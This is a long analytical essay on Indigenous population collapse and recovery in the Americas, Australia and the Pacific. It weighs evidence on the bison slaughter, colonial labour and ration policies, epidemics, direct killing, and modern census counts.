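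In an earlier draft, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2019) tested whether the speed of the loss mattered. They measured how much of each nation's territory lost its bison between 1730 and 1870, and how much between 1870 and 1889. If bison once covered 80 percent of a territory, 30 percent in 1870 and none in 1889, the nation had lost 50 percentage points gradually and 30 suddenly. Nations with a sudden loss later had incomes about 40 percent below those of nations that never relied on bison, and nations with a gradual loss had incomes about 20 percent below. Heights fell by 5 to 9 centimetres more after a sudden loss than after a gradual one.

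The height result is fragile because its size depended on how the researchers classified branches of the Sioux and Ojibwe, some of which were hard to label as reliant on bison or not. In Canadian data they found no large income gap between sudden and gradual loss, perhaps because the speed of loss varied too little there. The 2023 version leaves the comparison of sudden and gradual loss out of its main analysis, and its smaller figure of 2 to 3 centimetres is safer to use. It is still reasonable to think that peoples who had a century to adjust suffered less.

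### How secure the estimates are

The height estimate assumes that, without the slaughter, heights in both groups of nations would have followed the same trend. Feir and colleagues checked people born before 1871 and found no significant difference in trend, though the bison nations seem to have been gaining slightly. When they allowed for that, the later decline remained, but was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and only for people born about five and twenty years after the slaughter began. The evidence therefore clearly suggests that the slaughter reduced heights, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

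Boas measured only survivors. If the smallest and weakest children died, the survivors would be taller on average than the whole generation would have been, and the estimate would be too low. If older people died in larger numbers, it could be too high. When Feir and colleagues assumed that 15 percent had died and that the dead would have been fairly short, their estimate of 2.62 centimetres moved to between 2.02 and 3.5. A comparison with a Cherokee census suggests that Boas's team may also have measured too many people from the top and bottom of society, but this would bias the result only if it happened differently for younger people in the bison nations.

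The child mortality result is weaker in one important way because it comes from a single census, in 1900, with no count from before the slaughter for comparison. The bison nations had been more mobile, and settlers had reached them at different times. Feir and colleagues adjust for these differences, but the census cannot show whether children in these nations had already been dying more often for some other reason. The evidence that the slaughter was the cause comes mainly from the agreement between mortality, heights and the share of girls.

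Other events of the same years are harder to rule out as causes. The United States was also fighting the Plains nations, taking their land and confining them to reservations. The height estimates allow for wars, land cessions, railways and settler numbers in each person's territory at the time of birth. According to the 2019 draft, reservation policy did not change sharply in these years, and people on the Plains who had spent longer on reservations were, if anything, taller. These checks make it unlikely that confinement alone explains the decline. But people generally needed a government agent's permission to leave a reservation, so they could not follow what game was left or look for work elsewhere. The study therefore measures the effect of losing the bison under confinement, which was probably larger than it would have been if people had been free to move.

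The income gap barely changes when the researchers account for terrain, farmland quality, the 1930s Dust Bowl, the division of reservations into private plots, or forms of self-government. They also used the cost of travel between nations' homelands and the cities that traded bison robes to predict which nations had been exposed. The gap remained, but travel costs predicted exposure poorly.

Their explanation for why the gap has lasted is less settled. In 2019 they stressed restrictions on movement and a lack of farming experience, since bison nations that had also farmed had almost caught up by 2000. In 2023 they stressed access to credit. Bison nations that were further from a bank in 1870 have lower incomes today, even among equally isolated reservations. They were also more likely to stay in low-paid farming. Both explanations could be partly right.

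None of this evidence shows how many people died because of the bison slaughter. The 2019 draft collected population figures for 65 nations and found that the bison nations lost nearly 70 percent of their people between 1780 and 1907, but that period also includes major smallpox epidemics. Estimates of the population loss among Plains peoples between 1774 and 1839 range from about 20 to 60 percent. Some historians think the main decline came only after the bison were gone, when hungry people had less resistance to disease.

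### Sheep in south-eastern Australia

South-eastern Australia has no similar comparison group, because sheep reached nearly all its good grassland within about fifteen years. The best records come from the Port Phillip District, now the state of Victoria. Settlers from Tasmania began bringing flocks there without permission in the mid-1830s, and in 1835 the governor of New South Wales declared them trespassers. An official who visited in 1836 reported 177 colonists and about 26,000 sheep. By 1851 there were about 77,000 colonists and six million sheep. The number of sheep grew by 44 percent a year, far faster than breeding alone would allow, because settlers were also bringing in animals by sea and overland.

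The sheep ate people's food directly. Women in the district dug the roots of murnong, or yam daisy, which grew thickly on the open plains. The squatter Edward Curr recalled in an 1883 memoir that his sheep learned to root up the murnong with their noses and lived mostly on it in their first year, after which it became scarce. Livestock also muddied waterholes and drove off kangaroos. Hungry people killed sheep and settlers took revenge, so the loss of food also led to some of the deaths in frontier violence.

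Victoria probably had 10,000 to 15,000 Aboriginal people in 1835, after smallpox had reduced the population. Officials counted about 2,000 in the early 1860s, which would be a fall of 80 to 87 percent in under thirty years. The starting figure is a modern estimate, and the count missed people who avoided officials. Lung diseases and syphilis spread in the same years, and syphilis also reduced births. The population collapsed as the sheep arrived, but we cannot tell from the records how many people would have lived if the diseases had come and they had kept their land.

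The colonial government had not planned this occupation but soon accepted it, and from 1836 it sold grazing licences for land that settlers had been forbidden to take. In 1848 the colonial secretary in London, Earl Grey, wrote that grazing leases should not stop Aboriginal people from hunting on the land. He clearly understood that sheep farming threatened their food, but there was hardly anyone on remote sheep runs to enforce the rule.

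### The army and a doubtful speech

In treaties with the United States in the late 1860s, the Plains nations gave up large territories in return for payments, public goods and the exclusive right to hunt the remaining herds. Feir and colleagues note that neither settlers nor Indigenous peoples seem to have expected the bison to disappear so quickly. By 1874 the danger was clear enough that Congress passed a bill to protect the bison, but President Grant vetoed it.

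The quotation most often cited as proof of an army plan is probably not authentic. It comes from a 1907 memoir by John Cook, a former buffalo hunter, in which General Philip Sheridan urges the Texas legislature in 1875 not to protect the bison. In the passage, reproduced as *Gen. Philip Sheridan Before the 1875 Texas Legislature*, Sheridan praises the hunters for doing more to settle the "vexed Indian question" than the army had, and proposes a medal with a dead buffalo on one side and a discouraged Indian on the other. Cook did not claim to have heard the speech, and introduced it with the words "so the story goes."

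Sheridan had died by 1907, so he could not deny the story. It also suited its author, who wanted the hunters remembered as national heroes, according to MeatEater's *What Really Happened to America's National Mammal*. No other source confirms it. The historian Dan Flores rejects the account, according to *Academic scare of my life!* (2019) on Greg's History Blog. The blog's author, who wrote a biography of Hornaday, admits that he cited the speech in his master's thesis. Feir and colleagues quoted the speech from a popular history in 2019 and left it out of the 2023 version of their paper.

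Better evidence survives from other officials. In an 1868 letter, General William Sherman suggested to Sheridan that they invite sportsmen from England and America for one great buffalo hunt to clear the herds. Columbus Delano, the secretary of the interior, wrote in his 1873 report that he would not seriously regret the bison's disappearance, since it would make Native people depend on farming sooner. These documents show that senior officials saw the loss of food as useful, but neither contains an order to exterminate the bison.

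Historians still disagree about whether such a policy existed. David Smits argued in 1994 that the army pursued one, partly on the evidence that commanders encouraged soldiers to kill bison for food, sport or target practice. According to a column in Connect Savannah, he also thought that Sheridan preferred to give potentially embarrassing orders orally. William Dobak objected that Smits relied on memoirs and private journals. A habit of giving spoken orders could explain why no written order exists, but the lack of a document isn't evidence for the policy.

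Feir and colleagues also argue that soldiers might have killed many northern animals without selling the skins, since hide exports from the northern herd were only a tenth of those from the south. But exports might also have been lower because the northern herd was smaller or because American tanneries kept more of the hides.

The demand for leather explains the southern slaughter even if the army had no plan, since the hunters came for money. The government is most clearly responsible for failing to protect hunting rights it had just promised by treaty, when some of its leaders hoped the herds would vanish.

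### Rations in western Canada

In Canada the intentions are better documented, because the government controlled the food that could replace the bison. The herds were gone from Saskatchewan by 1878 and from Alberta by 1880. While negotiating Treaty 6 in 1876, the government's representative, Alexander Morris, had promised rations in a "national famine."

Officials knew about the famine. Edgar Dewdney, the government's Indian commissioner in the west, reported finding about 1,300 people on the verge of starvation, including young men so weak that some could hardly walk. In December 1879, the Saskatchewan Herald reported that more than 25 people had starved to death in one camp at Blackfoot Crossing, according to Active History's *Old Tomorrow's Bicentennial* (2015).

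In *Clearing the Plains* (2013), the historian James Daschuk argues that the government used this hunger to gain control. According to a passage quoted by Canadian Political History (2018), bands that had refused a treaty had to accept one to get rations. Mosquito, Moosomin, Thunderchild and Little Pine, four leaders near Battleford, did so in 1879. Daschuk says the government's approach became harsher after the Conservatives won the 1878 election, according to Active History's *An Unsettling Prairie History* (2013). The new government cut staff, including medical workers who had been vaccinating people against smallpox. When the opposition still complained about the cost, Prime Minister John A. Macdonald promised to refuse emergency rations "until the Indians were on the verge of starvation." Officials sometimes responded to the crisis by building stockades around the ration houses. Many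 people offered to work for food, but the department did not have enough work for them.

Macdonald was defending his budget, and his promise shows that his government was prepared to let people come close to death to save money. Dewdney may have gone further at Fort Walsh in 1882, where he wanted to break up a large gathering of Cree. An article by Robert Innes, excerpted by the University of Saskatchewan, contrasts two accounts. Daschuk writes that Dewdney decided to issue more rations. The historian John Tobias writes that Dewdney objected when the police fed starving people against his orders, and that he hoped hunger would drive the Cree away. If Tobias is right, Dewdney wanted people to go hungry, even if he did not want them to die.

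Dewdney also turned away cut-price cattle from local ranchers during the hunger. This looks more like corruption than strategy, since OpenTextBC's *Confederation in Conflict* says he very likely had a financial interest in another supplier.

The Liberal member of parliament Malcolm Cameron accused the department of "a policy of submission shaped by a policy of starvation," one of the best-known phrases about the policy. The historian Ged Martin points out in *M.C. Cameron's indictment of Canada's Department of Indian Affairs, 1885-1891* that Cameron had business interests in the region and had earlier presented himself mainly as a spokesman for discontented settlers. Martin does not claim that the government was right on every point. The phrase is evidence of what the opposition alleged, and it is weaker evidence about the policy than Macdonald's own promise to parliament.

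In *The Department of Indian Affairs in the Dominion of Canada budget, 1882*, Martin also tests the starvation charge by looking at what the department spent on provisions, farming and other services. The yearly totals are a useful check on claims that Canada provided nothing, but only local ration records and officials' letters could show whether officials held food back from a particular band until it signed a treaty or moved.

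## Comparing regions: how much was disease and how much colonial rule

On the Great Plains, smallpox, war, confinement and the loss of the bison struck the same peoples within about a century, so nobody can divide the deaths neatly among these causes. Historians learn more by comparing places, or periods in one place, where one cause was present and another was absent. They can also use these comparisons to test the claim that unplanned processes killed far more people than deliberate killing did.

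### Hispaniola before smallpox

Smallpox, the first epidemic on record in Hispaniola, reached the island's people, the Taíno, in December 1518. In *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, the demographer Massimo Livi Bacci (2003) estimates that 200,000 to 300,000 of them lived there in 1492. He bases this on the island's crops, number of chiefs and gold production. The Spaniards counted 60,000 Taíno in 1508, 33,523 in 1510 and about 26,000 in 1514. In *La catastrofe non era un destino*, Livi Bacci (2005) puts the number left in 1518 at 12,000.

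The friars who governed the island reported in January 1519 that smallpox had killed almost a third of the Taíno. If 12,000 people were alive when it came, it killed about 4,000, whereas the population had fallen by 48,000 over the previous ten years. *¿Una primera epidemia americana de viruela en 1493?* (Cook 2003) gives 18,000 survivors, which implies about 27,000 people before the epidemic. By that estimate too, more than half of the people counted in 1508 were gone before smallpox arrived.

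Witnesses blamed the search for gold and the system that assigned Taíno to Spanish masters. The masters sent about a third of the able-bodied men to the mines for up to ten months a year, and other Taíno had to feed both the miners and the Spaniards. Livi Bacci uses rough numbers for 1502 to show what this could mean. Suppose 150,000 Taíno each grow one ration, just enough to live on. If 12,000 men go to the mines and grow nothing, and 3,000 Spaniards eat three rations each, 129,000 rations remain for 150,000 people, a shortfall of 14 percent. With 1.5 million Taíno and the same number of miners and Spaniards, the shortfall would be 1.4 percent. (Livi Bacci's own formula gives 36 and 3 percent, mainly because it seems to count some of the food twice.)

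The estimate of the starting population therefore affects which explanation looks plausible. If there were millions of Taíno, historians need an epidemic to explain how so few Spaniards could have done so much harm, but if there were 200,000, they do not.

Cook doubts that the island escaped epidemics for 25 years. According to letters by Columbus that came to light in the 1980s, smallpox killed three of the captives he was taking home as interpreters in 1493. One survivor took clothes ashore for his relatives, and the clothes could have carried the virus. But Cook concedes that no text mentions smallpox on the island that early. Livi Bacci also objects that the infection would have had to pass from person to person for about sixty days at sea, among Spaniards who were mostly immune.

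*Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola* (Cook 2002) also cites a colonist, Vázquez de Ayllón, who testified in 1517 that most of the Taíno women married to Spaniards had died, although they ate well and did no heavy work. His account fits disease better than overwork. But he wanted to make the labour grants permanent, so he had a reason to deny that the grants killed people. Cook concludes that overwork, hunger, contaminated water, disease and fighting all contributed.

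Peru offers a similar comparison, though the record is weaker. Livi Bacci dates the first documented epidemic there to 1546, after more than a decade of war between Spaniards and Incas and among the Spaniards. The Spanish armies never had more than 2,000 Spaniards, but they used huge numbers of Indigenous auxiliaries and burned the land they crossed. If smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, as some chroniclers suggest, the wars were not the only early cause of death.

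### Slave raids and the smallpox of 1696

Historians agree that smallpox caused a disaster in the North American Southeast at the end of the seventeenth century. Paul Kelton's *Epidemics and Enslavement* (2007) examines why it spread so far, and Elizabeth Fenn, a historian of smallpox, summarizes his argument in her Commonplace review, *Contemplating Contagion*. In Kelton's account, empty zones between rival peoples and limited trade kept new infections local before about 1659. English traders in Virginia and later Carolina then began buying captives. The Westos, armed with English guns, raided their neighbours for slaves until Carolina traders paid the Shawnees to destroy them. Other peoples took up raiding to avoid being captured themselves.

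Smallpox broke out in Virginia in 1696 and followed the trade routes to the Gulf Coast and the Mississippi by 1700. Many Native people had crowded into fortified villages for protection from slave raids, and the virus spread easily there. ANCHOR's *Disease and Catastrophe*, a North Carolina history resource, gives death rates of up to 90 percent in some communities. In Charleston, the same epidemic killed 200 to 300 of at most 5,000 settlers (about 5 percent), according to US Deadly Events' *Smallpox, Charleston, SC*. Many settlers had probably had smallpox before, so slaving alone doesn't explain the difference.

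Fenn finds the link between slaving and smallpox "utterly convincing" but thinks Kelton is too quick to rule out earlier epidemics. An infection could have travelled from Mexico through a chain of neighbours without direct trade. In another review, *Epidemics and Enslavement*, the anthropologist Gregory Campbell (2009) calls Kelton's account of the years before 1659 somewhat speculative. These objections weaken the claim that slaving was necessary for any large epidemic, but not the evidence on the 1696 outbreak.

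Kelton's later research on the Cherokee shows how war could undo an effective quarantine. Diepenbrock (2015) reports in *Book details misconceptions about smallpox's role in Native depopulation* that Cherokee villages in effect quarantined themselves by cutting off contact with outsiders while they performed a smallpox dance. In June 1760 a British army burned every town in the lower part of the nation, and the refugees carried smallpox to the middle towns. The British destroyed most of the middle towns in 1761, and people again fled with the disease.

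Kelton also found that a smallpox epidemic that historians had long said struck the Cherokee in 1780 was probably invented in the 1850s. Sources from the time describe American militias burning towns and crops, but no major epidemic. In this case at least, later writers blamed disease for damage that militias did.

### Missions and forced resettlement

Spanish officials moved scattered families into planned villages to make them easier to tax, govern and convert. In Peru the viceroy Francisco de Toledo did this with particular force in the 1570s, and Livi Bacci has no doubt that infections then spread faster, though nobody has measured by how much. Similarly, at Jemez in New Mexico the population collapsed only after missionaries had settled among the villages.

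The Jesuit missions of Paraguay also gathered people into large settlements, yet their Guaraní population tripled in the century before 1730. Epidemics struck about every fifteen years, but the Jesuits pressed everyone to marry very young, so births were high enough to replace the dead. They also kept out slave raiders from Brazil and settlers who wanted forced labour. One priest sent people with suspected smallpox to huts outside the town and moved them further away if the disease was confirmed. Some of the growth may have come from new converts, but the missions show that crowded populations did not always collapse when they kept their food, families and safety.

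### *Beyond Germs* and the case for disease

*Beyond Germs* (2015), which Kelton edited with Catherine Cameron and Alan Swedlund, extends this argument to much of North America. In its summary of the book, the University of Arizona Press (2016) calls the impact of disease "widely exaggerated" and argues that war, enslavement and loss of land helped cause epidemics, made them deadlier and slowed recovery. In a review, the medical geographer Jody Decker (2017) describes chapters that blame the mission system in Florida and colonial practices in the Southwest for much of the damage. Kelton argues in his chapter that violence reduced the Cherokee population more than smallpox did.

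The book makes a strong case that disease rarely acted alone. It is weaker on how much of the loss disease caused, because most chapters are qualitative and, as Decker notes, the contributors included no demographers or infectious disease experts. Even Jones, who wrote the opening chapter, had observed in 2003 that all explanations of the depopulation gave disease a decisive role.

Historians who see disease as the main cause rely most on central Mexico. Francis Brooks, a sceptic, argued in 1993 that the smallpox of 1520 there was mild. McCaa, in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, points out that the theory of virgin-soil epidemics would be in doubt if its best-documented case were wrong. Cook thinks McCaa's defence of the older view settled the matter.

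Livi Bacci's food calculation also supports the case for disease in Mexico. Around 1570, some 20,000 Europeans lived among 3.3 million Indigenous people. Even if each European ate three times as much as a local, they would have taken less than 4 percent of the food, so he attributes most of the decline there to epidemics. This average hides the burden on towns that had to supply mines and building works. Still, colonial labour demands did far more of the damage on a small island full of gold seekers than in a populous farming country with few colonists.

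### Why the shares can add up to more than 100 percent

Two historians can give different answers about how many deaths in one place were due to disease and how many to colonial rule, without either being wrong. In a hypothetical community of 1,000 people, an epidemic alone would kill 150, and driving people off their land would alone kill 50. If both happen together, 400 die, because hungry refugees in crowded camps catch the disease more often and have nobody to nurse them.

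Without the epidemic, 50 people would have died, so preventing it would have saved 350 of the 400 dead, or 87.5 percent. Without the displacement, 150 would have died, so preventing that would have saved 250, or 62.5 percent. The two shares add up to 150 percent because 200 of the deaths needed both causes and are counted in both shares.

A historian could divide those 200 deaths equally, which would bring the epidemic's total to 250 and the displacement's to 150. The totals would add up correctly, but the equal division is a choice that no evidence could confirm. For a real place, historians would have to estimate how many people would have died without each cause, and they seldom have a suitable comparison. A death register wouldn't solve this, since it would list most of these people as victims of disease.

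### Why Europe recovered from the plague

Plague struck Europe in 1348 and returned about half a dozen times over the next century. It killed up to 80 percent of those infected and, in Livi Bacci's account, left survivors with no immunity. Yet Europe lost no more than about a third of its people. Its population took well over a century to regain its old size, but it grew between epidemics. Widows and widowers remarried, and young couples who could now get land married earlier and had more children.

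Livi Bacci argues that colonial rule blocked this rebound in much of the Americas. Miners spent most of the year away from their wives. Spaniards took Indigenous women as wives, servants and concubines, and the children of these unions often did not count as Indigenous. Two towns on Hispaniola had only eight Taíno women for every ten men. Children under 14 made up about a tenth of the island's Taíno in 1514, far too few to replace their parents, though officials listing workers may have missed some children.

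A small difference in population growth between epidemics has a large effect over a century. Suppose an epidemic kills 30 percent of a population every 25 years. If the population grows by 1 percent a year in between, 65 percent of the original number remain after a hundred years and four epidemics. With no growth, 24 percent remain. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, 9 percent remain, a loss close to the one Koch and colleagues estimate for the whole hemisphere.

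Smallpox alone probably cannot account for the full population loss. Livi Bacci models a population of 1,000 people who all catch it, and half of them die. The disease returns every ten years and infects only the children born since the last epidemic, because older survivors are immune. Between epidemics, births equal deaths from other causes. After six epidemics 202 people are left, or 415 if smallpox kills 30 percent of those infected.

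The comparison with Europe has limits because plague was one disease, while people in the Americas faced smallpox, measles, typhus and others within a few generations. Livi Bacci notes that Europe's population kept growing when typhus and syphilis spread there around 1500, but most European adults were already immune to smallpox and measles. A series of new diseases could therefore have delayed recovery in the Americas even under milder rule, though the example of the Guaraní suggests that recovery was still possible.

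### Counts of direct killing

For a few places, historians have estimated how many people were killed outright by soldiers, police and settlers. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley added up killings in California from newspapers, letters and official reports. For the United States as a whole, the usual source is an 1894 government report on the 1890 census. It gave 30,000 Indigenous deaths in the country's wars, with 50 percent more as a safe estimate. In 2014 Raymond Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen estimated killings in Queensland, mainly from the activity of the Native Police, a force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers.

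| Place and period | People killed directly | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1846–73 | 9,492 to 16,094 | About 120,000 |
| United States, wars from 1775 to 1890 | 30,000 to 45,000 | About 500,000 after 1800, including Canada |
| Queensland, 1820s to early 1900s | About 65,000 | No agreed figure |

In California, direct killing equals 8 to 13 percent of the population loss. The share for the United States is at most about 9 percent, though the dates and borders don't match exactly. Both counts of killings are probably too low, because killers often had no reason to report what they did and an attack on a camp could leave no surviving witness.

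Queensland is the hardest case for the claim. The estimated 65,000 killings there equal about 3 percent of Australia's 1788 population if that population was 2.22 million, but more than a fifth if it was 300,000. The death toll is uncertain because most Native Police records are lost, and the two researchers had to multiply an assumed number of clashes by an average number of deaths. Henry Reynolds had earlier estimated about 20,000 killings for all of Australia.

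Deliberate infection adds little to these totals. Kelton finds proof of only one attempt, at Fort Pitt in 1763, when the British tried to give smallpox to the Delawares.

### Which forms of the claim survive

In most of the regions with evidence, far more people died of disease, hunger and overwork than by direct killing, though Queensland may be an exception. The claim that most deaths were unintended doesn't depend on disease being the main cause, because the masters who worked Taíno miners to death wanted their labour and lost it when they died.

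The death toll depended on how people were ruled, not only on the germs. On Hispaniola, most of the known decline came before the first recorded epidemic, and the Guaraní grew in number despite repeated epidemics. The first outbreaks in central Mexico are where germs would most plausibly have done the same damage under any rulers, but germs alone can't explain why the population there kept falling for a century.

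The comparison then depends heavily on how we classify unplanned deaths that followed from deliberate harm. The British burned the Cherokee towns on purpose but did not plan for the refugees to spread smallpox. In the invented community, if soldiers had been ordered to drive the people off their land, 250 of the 400 deaths would not have happened without that order, even though the soldiers killed nobody themselves. If such deaths count as deliberate killing, the margin by which unplanned deaths outnumber deliberate killings shrinks sharply, and in some wars it may disappear.

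## Censuses since the low point: who survived and recovered

The Indigenous population of central Mexico fell for about a century after the conquest, and that of the United States did not begin a lasting rise until the twentieth century. Most of the larger colonised peoples eventually grew again.

The lowest United States census count of American Indians was 237,200 in 1900, according to Passel's *The Growing American Indian Population, 1960–1990*. The count stayed near 250,000 from 1890 to 1920, so the exact year of the low matters little. Thornton (2001), in *Trends Among American Indians in the United States*, estimates a low of about 375,000 around 1900 for the United States, Canada and Greenland together. Other scholars' estimates are higher.

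| People | Low point | Recent number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | 1.1 million, about 1605 | 7.4 million speakers of Indigenous languages in all of Mexico, 2020 | Cook and Borah's estimate; Mexican census |
| United States | 237,000, 1900 | 3.7 million with no other race, 9.7 million in all, 2020 | Passel; US census |
| Māori | About 42,000, 1896 | About 890,000, 2023 | New Zealand censuses |
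| Native Hawaiians | About 40,000, 1900 | About 680,000, 2020 | Censuses, including people of part-Hawaiian ancestry |
| Indigenous Fijians | About 84,000, 1921 | About 476,000, 2007 | Fijian censuses |
| Aboriginal Australians | Roughly 75,000, early 1930s | About 980,000, 2021, with Torres Strait Islanders | Official estimates |

The two columns count somewhat different groups. Around 1900, officials usually decided who was Indigenous, while today people decide for themselves and can often report several ancestries. The Australian low-point figure is especially rough, because until 1967 the constitution excluded Aboriginal people from official population totals. In Mexico, about 23 million people consider themselves Indigenous, three times the number who speak an Indigenous language. The Indigenous count in the United States has risen sixteenfold since 1900, or fortyfold if it includes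 people who also report another race.

### Who counts as Native American

The US census recorded 5.2 million people as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, in 2010 and 9.7 million in 2020. Births cannot explain a rise of more than 80 percent in ten years. Native Americans had about the lowest fertility of any group measured in 2022 (Van Dam, 2023, *The Native American population exploded, the census shows. Here’s why*).

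For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau changed both the form and the way it coded the answers. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), people who ticked White or Black now had a line for writing their origins. The Bureau coded up to six origins per person, compared with two in 2010, and could add a race based only on a written origin. Someone who ticked only White and wrote "Scottish, Romanian, Italian and Cherokee" was counted as both White and American Indian. The number of people recorded as at least part Cherokee rose from 770,000 to about 1.5 million, while the number recorded as only Cherokee fell slightly. The form also offered Aztec as an example for the first time, and the number of people who gave it as their only origin rose nearly twentyfold, to 387,000.

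The U.S. Census Bureau's *A Look at the Largest American Indian and Alaska Native Tribes* (2023) gives growth rates that can be used to roughly divide the 4.5 million increase. The number of people who reported only an American Indian or Alaska Native group grew by about 240,000, or 11.5 percent. The number who reported only a Latin American Indian group, such as Aztec or Maya, grew by about 590,000. Nearly all the rest of the increase, more than 3.5 million, was among people who also had another race on their record. The 240,000 is about 5 percent of the total increase, but it probably understates real growth, since people of mixed ancestry also have children.

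Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, compared the Bureau's household surveys from 2019, before the new coding, and 2021, after it. Between the two surveys, the "White and Native" group overtook "Native alone." By 2021 the largest Native subgroup was people coded as White and Native who had named no Native ancestry on a separate question. That question records only two ancestries, so it would miss a more distant one listed third. Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The "Rise" of Multiracials?*, also attribute most of the growth in the multiracial population to data processing, and some to natural growth. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, because the Bureau has not published results for the same answers coded under both sets of rules.

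According to the National Academies, the same census also undercounted American Indians on reservations more than the 2010 census did, so it may have exaggerated growth in the cities and missed some growth on tribal land.

Identity changes had already affected the count between 1960 and 1990. Passel measures them with a simple balance:

later population = earlier population + births − deaths + unexplained remainder

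In 1960 there were 551,700 Native Americans. Over the next thirty years there were 948,700 births and 186,500 deaths, so the 1990 census should have counted about 1,313,900 people. It counted 1,959,200. The difference of about 645,000, a third of the 1990 total, was mostly people who had not previously called themselves American Indian. In the 1950s, when census takers usually assigned race by appearance or local knowledge, the difference was only 1,900.

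Census ages confirm that part of the growth came from people newly identifying as American Indian. Without immigration, a group born in the same decade can only shrink as its members die, but the 1950 census counted 96,000 American Indians born in the 1940s and the 1990 census counted 223,000. Few of the added people were immigrants. Some may have had little or no Native ancestry, while others had probably kept quiet about theirs because of the stigma.

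Even without the unexplained remainder, the population more than doubled in thirty years, though this recovery is much smaller than the headline counts show.

### How populations began to grow again

Once most adults are immune to a disease, it mainly affects children, and healthy adults can nurse them. This happened on Rotuma when measles returned in 1927–28. Vaccination gives the same protection without a deadly first epidemic. Among the Amazonian societies that Walker and colleagues studied, recorded epidemics came about seven years apart on average, and the gaps grew longer with time since contact.

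Epidemics can also leave a population ready to grow. Walker and colleagues argue that most epidemics disproportionately kill infants and old people, so the survivors are mainly adults who can have children. On Rotuma, however, measles killed young adults at a higher rate than old people.

The fullest record of recovery comes from Brazil. In *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014) analysed censuses of 238 surviving societies, most of them covering the previous 40 to 50 years. The 22 societies with estimates from before peaceful contact had then been 5.5 times larger on average than societies were at contact, which means roughly four-fifths of the people were gone before peaceful relations began. Another set of 24 societies lost a further 43 percent on average after contact. The lowest counts came about nine years after contact.

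Most of the surviving societies then grew quickly. In censuses taken more than ten years after contact, the median growth rate was about 4 percent a year. About 85 percent of the societies grew over their whole record since contact. A curve fitted to the first twenty years levels off at a lower 2.8 percent. A group that had lost 80 percent of its people would need about 41 years to regain its old size at 4 percent, and 58 years at 2.8 percent.

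The lower rate is probably closer to what births alone produced. Growth of 4 percent is among the fastest on record for any human population, and Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that some increases came from immigration and groups merging.

They found no sign that growth depended on the year of contact or the distance to a road or town. This seems to conflict with the evidence that epidemic death rates fell over the twentieth century. But medical care could reduce epidemic deaths without changing how fast the survivors multiply afterwards. Distance to a town is also a poor measure of whether a nurse visited.

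### How small a group can survive

The lowest counts in the Brazilian data range from 2 to 3,086 people, with a median of 108. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the minimum viable size is around 100. The median only weakly supports this, since half of the societies survived with fewer people than that. Three of them, the Arikapú, the Aruá and the Karipuna of Rondônia, apparently recovered from fewer than ten people.

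Their simulations are more informative. The model simulates a group for 100 years, with typical birth and death rates and extra deaths in the first twenty years to represent contact. It counts a group as extinct when one person is left. In 1,000 runs for each combination of conditions, groups that began with two people died out 98 percent of the time, while groups that began with more than 500 almost never did. Chance decides most outcomes in the smallest groups, because a few deaths or a run of sons can leave nobody able to have children. Lower mortality and higher fertility help most in groups of around 15. The model leaves out inbreeding, so the real risk for tiny groups is probably higher.

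Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, give a lower threshold. They write that a contacted group has reasonable long-term prospects if it stays above about 30 to 50 people. They cite earlier work for this, apparently the 2014 study, so their threshold is a different reading of the same evidence, not a second measurement.

Their own research used satellite images to follow the forest clearings of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. One group of about 400 people was growing. The other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizable growth. Eight groups is a small sample, and a group that gave up gardening to hunt would also seem to shrink in these images. *Genetic insights into the peoples who shaped the American continent* reports about 114 registered isolated peoples in the Brazilian Amazon alone.

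Governments in Brazil, Peru and Colombia generally leave isolated peoples alone. Walker and colleagues think this is wrong for groups that are not growing, and recommend contact if a government can provide doctors, food and land protection for a long time. That condition is hard to meet. The Yora had such care for six months at most.

### What helped, besides numbers

A small group with friendly neighbours has better prospects than an equally small, isolated one, because its members can find husbands and wives elsewhere. Walker and colleagues consider lone villages especially vulnerable. Marrying outsiders can also help if the children remain members. Cherokee families traced descent through the mother and used marriage to bring outsiders into their kinship system, which is one reason so many Americans now report Cherokee ancestry.

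Refuges such as the forest of the Hitnü and the missions of the Guaraní protected some peoples from raids, labour demands or infection. But when the Beothuk of Newfoundland retreated inland from the colonists, they lost much of their access to the coast that had fed them, and they disappeared as a people in the nineteenth century.

Land kept by treaty gave people somewhere to recover. The Navajo, whom the US army had driven into captivity, returned to part of their homeland under an 1868 treaty. They are now the largest group among people who report only one American Indian identity, and their reservation has nearly ten times as many American Indian residents as the second largest. This comparison cannot show how much the land contributed, because the Navajo were already a large nation when they signed.

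### Peoples who disappeared

Hamilton and colleagues estimate that about 75 percent of the known Indigenous societies of Brazil became extinct after Europeans arrived. Others were close to extinction in 2014, when five Akuntsu and four Juma remained. The last man of another people, whom outsiders called Tanaru, lived alone in the forest of Rondônia until he died in 2022.

A people can disappear without all its members dying. Survivors often joined a neighbouring society and were counted as growth in its next census. On Hispaniola, officials often left out children with Spanish fathers, so the Taíno disappeared from official lists while some of their descendants still lived on the island. In North America, survivors of several broken tribes sometimes joined to form new ones.

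These losses distort the evidence on recovery, because the Brazilian growth rates come only from societies that lasted long enough to be counted. If three-quarters of all societies died out and 85 percent of the rest grew, only about 21 percent recovered. The true share may be even lower, because the list of known societies leaves out any that vanished before someone recorded their names.

The same bias makes the simulated risk of extinction too low, because the model's growth rates come from survivors. The sample for the years just after contact is also small, at 67 growth estimates from 24 societies, and the study excludes 43 groups whose land crosses a national border. The study is good evidence that small populations can rebound quickly, but not that they usually did.

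### Land, language and self-government

Population growth did not restore the other things people had lost. In 1990 only about 22 percent of Native Americans in the United States lived on reservations or other land held in trust for them. According to Thornton, about a quarter spoke an Indigenous language at home. Only about 60 percent of those who called themselves American Indian belonged to a federally recognised tribe, including most Navajo but only a third of Cherokee.

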